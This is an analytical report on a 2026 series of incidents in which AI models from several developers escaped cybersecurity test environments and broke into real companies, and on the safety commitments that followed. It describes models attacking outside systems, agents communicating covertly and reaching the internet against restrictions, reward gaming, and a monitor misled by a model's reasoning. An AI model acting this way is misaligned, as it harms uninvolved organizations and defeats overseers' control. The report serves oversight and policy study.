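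*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the most developed sceptical argument about the companies themselves. It contrasts AI developers with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable causes of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, the supplement argues, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. This is a stronger form of the third prediction. It applies best to a model's motives, because engineers can trace how a model got out of a test environment just as they trace any break-in. A developer might therefore learn a great deal about its network but very little about the model's motives.

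*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that the lesson of a disaster is not self-evident. The essay imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped following the story. The essay therefore argues that the public should understand the risk before anything happens. A commenter quotes Gwern Branwen's related argument that, because nothing terrible happens in a warning shot by definition, people who want to carry on can call it a minor bug, patch it and take more risks. Kim and Miner's finding that banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures is evidence against this. But a bank that nearly closes has plainly been in trouble, whereas an AI system that misbehaves harmlessly may only look silly.

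Another commenter on that essay thought the debate focused on the wrong purpose. Investigators study plane crashes for the engineering detail, since everybody already wants planes to be safe, and the commenter thought AI accidents could be useful in the same way. That works if other companies get the detail. Airlines learn from each other's crashes because a public body investigates them and publishes its findings. AI developers had no equivalent body that could compel a rival to explain an accident.

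Surveys of forecasters support the sceptics less than they seem to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. According to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, the participants who doubted the danger put it at 0.10%, and would have raised that only to 0.25% after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. This small change doesn't show that they expected indifference, because someone who expects the world to react strongly to such a disaster has good reason not to raise the estimate much. The post considers this explanation and rejects it, asking what would happen after a pause ended.

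That post set a high standard, counting a warning shot as convincing only if it makes more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. A reply gave the example of a model caught clearly subverting security measures in an attempt to escape. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* took a middle position, arguing that the response could go well or badly and that people should decide beforehand what they would do. After the Hugging Face incident, a reader commented that it seemed to be the kind of event the essay had described.

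*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that the reaction to AI-assisted cyberattacks will lead to more use of AI for defence. If so, after a break-in by an AI model, developers could spend heavily on security without slowing work on the next model. The paper dates from July 2026 or later, so it has the same benefit of hindsight as the six predictions.

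## How AI developers responded to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Disclosures from July to September

Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not whose agents they were. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. It connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Over the next two months, three other developers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported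 similar events.

| Date | Organization | What it disclosed | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | Its own monitoring |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models' part in that break-in | A security alert on 19 July |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three intrusions by its models | A search prompted by OpenAI's news |
| 4 August | AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its tests | A security alert on 28 July |
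| 4 August | OpenAI | Two more cases, in tests by outside organizations | Notices from the testers |
| 5 August | Meta | One intrusion | A press report the same day |
| 9 September | Anthropic | A fourth intrusion | Preparing records for an outside reviewer |
| September | Google | Intrusions at three companies in May | A press report |

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the only organization in the table that began a search because of another organization's incident. The others responded to an alert, a notice or a reporter. But Anthropic's search probably prompted some of the later disclosures, because it uncovered a fault at a testing firm that other developers also used.

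AISI did not react to OpenAI's news in time. On 25 July, four days after the announcement, it began a test that gave models open internet access, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the test within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm. It admitted it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. But OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas AISI had put its models online on purpose, so the news did not directly reveal the weakness in AISI's setup.

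Meta issued a statement the day the news site The Information reported the intrusion. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside tester and said it was investigating, according to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. In a letter of 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment of its models, its detection of anomalies, and its rules for weakening safeguards during tests.

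Google confirmed the intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). In the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. The intrusions happened in May, but Google may not have learned of them until the testing firm audited its work in late July. In that case, Google would still have known for several weeks before the newspaper did.

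### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests that day after finding the first suspicious records, and by the next day it had found three intrusions among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other labs to do similar reviews. Two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

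Only six of the 141,006 runs contained an intrusion, about one in 23,500. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of reading at least one of the six.

Anthropic followed OpenAI in asking whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been closed, rather than copying OpenAI's remedy. Claude had done so because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. A company that had only patched the flaw OpenAI's models exploited would have missed this problem. HD Supply's board did something similar when news of the Equifax breach led it to review its whole security programme.

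The first search missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many tests and training tasks outside cybersecurity. A scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic (2026), which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, reported no further cases of similar severity. Because Claude did the review, a shared blind spot could have hidden a case, but the search found all four known intrusions again.

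In September Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it had described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had apparently mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of the exercise. Anthropic now said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

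Another developer that read only the July account would have checked its network settings. The corrected account in September gave developers a reason to examine their models as well, but by then the news was seven weeks old, and fewer people at other companies may have been reading closely.

OpenAI was slower to supply detail. By 24 July executives at other AI companies were pressing it to explain how the break-in had happened, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. In the meantime it released some updates, including the name of the software whose flaw the models had used, so peers could check for that flaw sooner.

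### One testing firm, four developers

Apart from the Hugging Face break-in and AISI's case, the intrusions by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models all happened in tests by Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models. Developers hire such firms for an outside opinion and for more varied tests than they could write themselves. In Irregular's tests, a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The network should have been closed, but a misconfiguration left some test machines connected to the internet, even though the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Some of the models then attacked real companies.

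This kind of fault went unnoticed for about half a year. Anthropic's earliest intrusion dates from January and Google's from May. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July search. Four rivals had the same weakness because they bought tests from the same supplier.

The shared supplier also sped up the repair. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 4 August that Irregular had paused the tests, added safeguards and said that the problems were no longer active. If so, one repair protected all of Irregular's customers, including any that had ignored the news.

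The AI testing firm Irregular would not say whether other clients had experienced the same problem, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In early August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer. Google's intrusions became public about six weeks later.

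In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular described how its staff had given a fictional company a name that matched a real domain and had missed the match in their initial check. Outside experts found that the account lacked detail. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the post gave no total number of incidents, and no dates or criteria that would let anyone check the improvements. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

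Irregular also argued that the cases were not separate incidents, because they came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three intrusions involved a different fictional scenario. The difference matters to other testing firms, because a network that is open in many tests is a bigger problem than a badly chosen name, which is easy to correct. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely.

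Customers can put pressure on a supplier too. Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- no internet access by default, with a check of that setting before each test
- an attempt by the model itself, under supervision, to find holes in the test environment
- confirmation that each task has a solution, since models facing impossible tasks tend to look for other ways through
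- written limits on what the model may attack, phrased as instructions
- live monitoring that ends a run when the model oversteps those limits

Testing firms often work for several developers, so terms set by one large customer may improve the tests that its rivals buy. Boxenbaum and Jonsson count such pressure from customers as a softer form of coercion. The pressure is limited because Anthropic needs outside testers and depends on them to report honestly whether they follow the terms. Better tests at Irregular also would not have prevented AISI's incident, because AISI ran its own tests.

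### What OpenAI's staff saw in May

OpenAI saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an AI agent communicating with other agents through an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet. Both violated the restrictions on their environment. The agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known security hole and rebuilt the system, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet.

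According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The outage was a near-failure, and OpenAI treated it as a fault in one system. Shaikh and Siponen would expect such a narrow repair after a minor incident. The team that had seen the agents communicating could have shown the security staff that the problem was wider, but the two groups did not combine what they knew in time. Other developers could not learn from a warning that had not passed between teams inside OpenAI.

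OpenAI has since changed how it escalates such signs. It says it is writing clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This addresses the May failure fairly directly, as long as the staff on duty are willing to stop an expensive run.

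### What each organization says it changed

In the table, "announced" means the organization has promised a change or is still working on it, and "implemented" means the organization says the change is in place. No row qualifies for the label "checked by outsiders". Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Organization | Change | Status |
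|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated environments for running code that models write | Announced, partly in place |
| OpenAI | Tighter barriers between risky work and the internet | Implemented |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of its strongest models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools | Implemented |
| OpenAI | Automatic alerts to staff, with the 30-minute rule | Implemented |
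| OpenAI | Automatic shutdown in severe cases | Announced |
| OpenAI | Review of how outside organizations test its models | Announced |
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some training, largest planned run on hold | Implemented, run still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Live monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person | Implemented |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal security tests | Implemented |
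| Anthropic | Terms for outside testers | Implemented |
| Anthropic | Pause of several weeks in riskier reinforcement learning | Implemented, mostly over by 31 August |
| AISI | Finer control of internet access, live monitoring, audit of past tests | Announced, under way |
| Irregular | Extra safeguards in its test environment | Implemented |
| Irregular | White paper on safe testing | Announced |

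Outsiders mostly checked the account of what had gone wrong. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its reconstruction. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) discusses what OpenAI had still not disclosed. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate its four intrusions, and access to its staff and to records from other periods. AISI also planned a METR review.

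Three organizations thus turned to the same reviewer, METR. That could help the lessons spread, since METR can ask one organization about a problem it has seen at another. But if METR tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it may do so at all three.

Some of the most useful changes were easy to make because the tools already existed. Before the incident, OpenAI had automated monitors reading the reasoning its models write as they work. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that system with hindsight from the investigation, so it should catch this incident but may still miss a different one.

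Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its first three intrusions. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reviews records afterwards for sabotage and serious recklessness missed the most worrying case. The model's written reasoning had treated the internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to wrongly classify the activity as causing no real harm. Anthropic published this failure, which makes its more favourable results easier to believe.

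Anthropic says that most of the security work it described in August came before the July incidents, though a reader who saw only the list could easily credit it to them. Its company-wide effort to strengthen security began in early April, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. In April it also began a freeze of about a month on changes to its reinforcement learning tasks so it could clean them up. By Anthropic's account, this earlier work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. Its handling of those tests also changed fastest after July, which is the best evidence that the incident caused the change rather than merely coinciding with it.

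OpenAI's slowdown has more than one cause. The company paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and used the time to strengthen its research systems and move staff to security and safety. But OpenAI says its new safeguards also respond to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that the decision was not about a single incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He said OpenAI's most capable models had shown varying degrees of misalignment, meaning they behaved in ways their developers did not intend, while advancing faster than the company expected. The break-in may have brought forward a pause that would have happened anyway.

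Evidence on whether the risk has fallen is scarce. Anthropic built a simulated exercise resembling the Mythos 5 case, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks that better training tasks explain the improvement, and some of that work predates July. It also warns that the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the figures may be a poor guide to behaviour on the real internet.

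### Developers that published no review

Anthropic urged other labs to search their own records, but few published anything comparable. Meta and Google confirmed intrusions after reporters had learned of them, and neither appears to have published the method and results of a search, or a list of changes. They may have searched and made changes privately. They could also have learned of the problem from Irregular's notices without searching.

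There is no known public review by xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In a framework dated 30 June, less than two weeks before the break-in, xAI (2026) wrote that it might run additional evaluations after a serious incident. It is unclear whether this would include an incident at a rival.

It is unclear whether Chinese developers reviewed their tests. A lack of English-language press coverage would be weak evidence that they did not, because a developer could have published its findings in Chinese or kept them private. The July weakness could affect any developer, American or not, that tests a capable model in a poorly isolated environment.

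Some companies took the incident as a lesson about defenders' access to AI more than about the containment of models under test. Hugging Face's staff had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX and dozens of other companies launched a safety initiative focused on open models, as OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* describes.

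In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the initiative and called the idea that voluntary industry initiatives could substitute for government action an illusion. The initiative may still help organizations defend themselves, but it does not show whether its members' own models have broken out of tests.

### The predictions after two months

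Evidence through the end of September partly contradicts the prediction that costly changes would come later than cheap ones. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its search, a week before it published anything. Anthropic and OpenAI then both paused some training within weeks. They acted sooner than the breached companies in the job-advertisement study, perhaps because their managers control training runs directly and can stop one without hiring anyone or buying anything.

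The other half of that prediction, that few companies would make such sacrifices, has held so far. Only two developers are known to have slowed or paused their work, and both had found intrusions by their own models. This fits the earlier cases, where organizations that had an incident themselves usually changed more than their peers. Most of the pauses were temporary, and outsiders have not confirmed them.

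As predicted, most leading developers took a visible step within three months, though Google's was little more than confirming a newspaper report. The prediction was easy to get right because reporters were asking every company the same questions.

Developers also fixed the specific failure first. Anthropic says its first priority was containment and monitoring, and OpenAI began with controls on its research systems. But both soon went further than predicted. Anthropic widened its search to many tests and training tasks outside cybersecurity, and OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

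These efforts are also some evidence against the argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong inside it. Anthropic investigated the causes by rerunning its models from points in the record, examining their internal activity and deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks. That model learned to pursue high scores by harmful means, and it broke out of its test environment in simulations. Yet Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so the supplement's doubt about whether engineers can trace a model's motives still stands.

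AI developers have a mixed record of volunteering information. Anthropic came forward within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, while another company was taking most of the blame, which is consistent with the prediction. Meta and Google waited for reporters. However, Anthropic was still volunteering information in late August and September. It disclosed the fourth intrusion, misconfigured test environments that its models had used without compromising any outside system, and its decision in February to undo three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. The last two are near-failures of a kind that companies usually keep to themselves. Anthropic has also promised to publish such findings regularly. Whether it does so in a quiet year will be a better test of its willingness to volunteer information than its disclosures that summer.

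Two months is too short to judge which practices will last, and there has not yet been a second incident that would fairly test whether responses weaken. The later disclosures are not a good test either, because most of them came from the fault at Irregular, which the firm says it had already repaired.

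## Which commitments AI companies made afterwards and how binding they are

In the weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, AI developers mostly made internal changes. From September 2026 they also promised outside checks, while the US government prepared its own tests of new models. Developers had been making safety promises for three years by then, so the break-in did not necessarily cause the promises that followed it.

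### Safety frameworks before any serious failure

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and committed the company to having certain safeguards ready before its models reached each level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish similar documents before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs around that date, and xAI published a draft. METR counted twelve companies with such a document in 2025.

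No accident prompted these policies, and the pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described explain them better. METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted the idea, and companies that compete for the same safety researchers had reason to match one another. The summits added soft coercion. Several of the largest companies published their policies within weeks of the Paris deadline, as organizations do under a mandate, although nobody could have fined a company for missing it.

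The frameworks took eight months to spread among the three leading developers and about nine more to reach the other large American ones. A promise made after the July break-in must have come faster than that, or gone further than the frameworks, to be evidence that the break-in mattered.

The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had published did not prevent the intrusions of 2026, when models from all four companies broke into outside systems during tests. The frameworks may still be useful, because they mainly address catastrophes such as engineered pandemics rather than poorly isolated test machines.

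The frameworks are now legally binding in California. Since January 2026, a state law, SB 53, has required major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has barred them from making misleading statements about whether they do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first dispute under the law. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, but replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

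The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The penalty for a violation could run into millions of dollars, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little because companies choose their own plans and may change them, as long as they don't break them or lie about them. OpenAI has used that freedom in its framework, which since 2025 has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

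Publishing a framework still gives outsiders a basis for complaint when a company appears to break it. The Midas Project could bring its complaint only because OpenAI had written down what it would do. This gives companies some reason to keep their next version vague.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of five AI companies posted on X calling for embedded evaluators, all within about thirty hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was first, on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI followed an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine. Satya Nadella of Microsoft posted the next day.

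This was much faster than the spread of safety frameworks. The five may have agreed on it beforehand, they may have been answering the same critics after a summer of disclosures, or none of them may have wanted to be the only one silent once Amodei had spoken. A post takes minutes to write and a framework takes months, so the speed is weak evidence of how much any of them intended to change.

Less than a week later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed an open letter setting out what the offer would have to include. The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and be free to publish their findings and evidence. A company could black out sensitive details such as trade secrets or customers'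 data, but only for a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the company's board without executives filtering what they say.

An evaluator who depends on one company's fees may soften a report to keep the contract, so the signatories want funding that would continue after an unflattering finding, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. They also want to exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company. Irregular, which sells tests to several developers, would probably fail that last condition.

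Several signatories run organizations that evaluate AI, so they could gain work if companies accept the letter's conditions. But the conditions would also limit what those organizations could sell. The letter points to an existing standard for evaluators, AEF-1, and cites a METR risk report from May 2026 as an early example of its use, so some evaluators were already working on similar terms before July.

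Even a fully independent evaluator may not find much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Anthropic's staff overlooked intrusions for months in records they could read freely. An outsider with the same access but less time would probably have done no better. What an evaluator can establish depends on which questions the contract covers, how many records they read, and whether anyone can repeat the analysis.

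Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies keep this promise, and a company that drops it breaks no rule. Its reputation might suffer, but only if outsiders can tell an embedded evaluator from a visiting one. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic, for example, is long enough to investigate past events but not to watch how the company behaves a year later. It is unclear whether any company has accepted all five of the letter's conditions.

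### The White House accord

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, although Nadella had joined the call for embedded evaluators two weeks earlier.

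The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
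4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone in the other layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer describes almost exactly what happened in July, so there is little doubt that the incidents shaped the text. It fits the prediction that developers address a specific failure before the general weakness, although the accord also covers biological and chemical risks.

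The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from safety staff, could matter most because it gives their warnings a way around the executives. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The committee works only if staff are willing to use it and its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

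The companies agreed to less than the signatories of the open letter had asked for, at least in the terms described publicly.

| What the letter's signatories asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with no ownership ties to the company, no other significant business with it and no pay that depends on their findings | An independent auditor, with no definition of independence |
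| Several evaluators with different expertise | One auditor or evaluator |
| Published methods, terms of access and findings | Reports to a committee of the company's board |
| Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | Not specified |
| Access like that of senior employees who assess risk | Not specified |

Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, made a similar criticism in a November opinion article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She notes that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or set the scope too narrowly to cover the largest risks, and customers could still read a favourable report as a general endorsement. Schellman sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. But Swift's experience supports the criticism,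 since Swift began certifying assessors only after the quality of their work had proved inconsistent.

The accord's signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and Amodei used the same words. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing.

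### Auditors before standards

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published a schedule (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place.

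The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will audit against. Swift, by contrast, published each year's controls long before banks had to report on them. An auditor hired in December may spend January helping to write the standards and then judge its own work, which is the conflict of interest that Desai warns about. A company could also find out what its auditor is likely to accept and write its standards to match.

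Hiring auditors before the standards are ready may be reasonable, because finding an auditor and agreeing a contract takes time, and the audit itself can start later. The companies set no date by which an auditor must finish, so an audit could wait for the standards. That missing deadline is a bigger gap than the order, because a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet its commitment in full, and receive no report for two years.

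Each company can apparently write its own standards, because the companies committed to "minimum internal standards", in the words of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If one company's standards require a check of every test machine's internet connection and another's require a yearly policy review, both could pass. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which could solve this problem in time. The commitment to a board committee review is weaker still, because the companies said only that they "will aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January.

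A team, an auditor and a board meeting cost little for companies that spend billions on computers. Obeying an auditor who said that a model was not safe to train or release would cost much more, but the accord's public terms don't require companies to do so, beyond the general duty to fix the problems they find.

### Early access for the US government

The government's testing framework appeared only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in but was not a reaction to it. Trump had ordered it on 2 June, about six weeks before Hugging Face reported the intrusion (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, the Commerce Department had already announced agreements that let it evaluate companies' models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think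 tank, traces the June order to Anthropic's April announcement of how well its Mythos model could hack, which was a demonstration of what AI can do rather than a failure.

The framework covers only the risk of cyberattacks. National security officials build a secret benchmark that measures how well a model can carry them out, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. A participating developer then gives the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to "trusted partners", companies such as operators of critical infrastructure that receive advanced models early.

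In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from research centres that the government already funds, which do not depend on money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Liu considers the extra time this would take manageable.

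Outsiders cannot easily judge the framework because the White House declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials would not tell reporters which companies had seen it or when tests would begin. The tests themselves should stay secret because a developer could train a model to do badly on questions it has seen, but that doesn't explain why the rules for taking part are secret too. Smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy, judging by the headline and opening of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They may have to satisfy rules that only their larger rivals have read.

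The tests would probably not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing, and the government gets access only when a developer is preparing to release a model.

However, this arrangement may be the hardest of them to refuse. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The think tank argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies that resist its requests, and sees the export controls as an implicit threat to future models. The think tank often criticises the administration, but the argument doesn't depend on its politics, because developers will remember the forced withdrawal when they decide whether to share their next models.

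### A rating scale and a delayed training run

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023, proposed a common scale for rating *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The scale accounts for how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, according to the headline of Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

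The scale measures severity but contains no promise that a company could break. It covers people misusing a model, whereas in July the models misbehaved on their own. But a shared scale makes it easier for companies to tell one another about near-failures, because "severity 8" means the same at each company and reveals little about how the trick worked. Scales can also become binding later. CVSS began as a voluntary system, and the payment card industry then built it into its security rules. Under those rules, a company that handles card payments fails a required scan if it has a flaw rated 4 or higher.

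Anthropic's delay of a training run was a bigger sacrifice than any of the other pledges. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on making models more capable.

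The six-week delay will slow AI only slightly. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is unsurprising, since researchers can use the time to prepare a better run while rivals continue their work. But the delay is worthwhile, even if it postpones nothing, if the company uses it to fix a vulnerability that attackers or a model would have exploited.

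Amodei, who made the decision, said that no incident had prompted it. It may still be connected to the July break-in, because the intrusions had shown Anthropic where its security was weak. No outsider is known to be checking whether the run has started early. Rivals and journalists might notice an early start, since a large run involves many employees, but Anthropic would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

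### What happens when a company breaks its word

The table compares the commitments. "Reputation" means that the only likely penalty is bad publicity.

| Commitment | Under way before July 2026? | Who checks | Penalty for breaking it | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Yes, since 2023 | Watchdog groups and, in California, the attorney general | Fines in California, otherwise reputation | Low, since the company writes the rules |
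| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Evaluators, on terms the company accepts | Reputation | Loss of secrecy, possible bad reports |
| White House accord | No | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | Reputation | Low, unless an auditor objects to a model |
| US testing framework | Yes | The NSA | None stated, but possible government retaliation | Up to 30 days' access for the government before release |
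| Jailbreak scale | Unclear | Nobody | None | Almost nothing |
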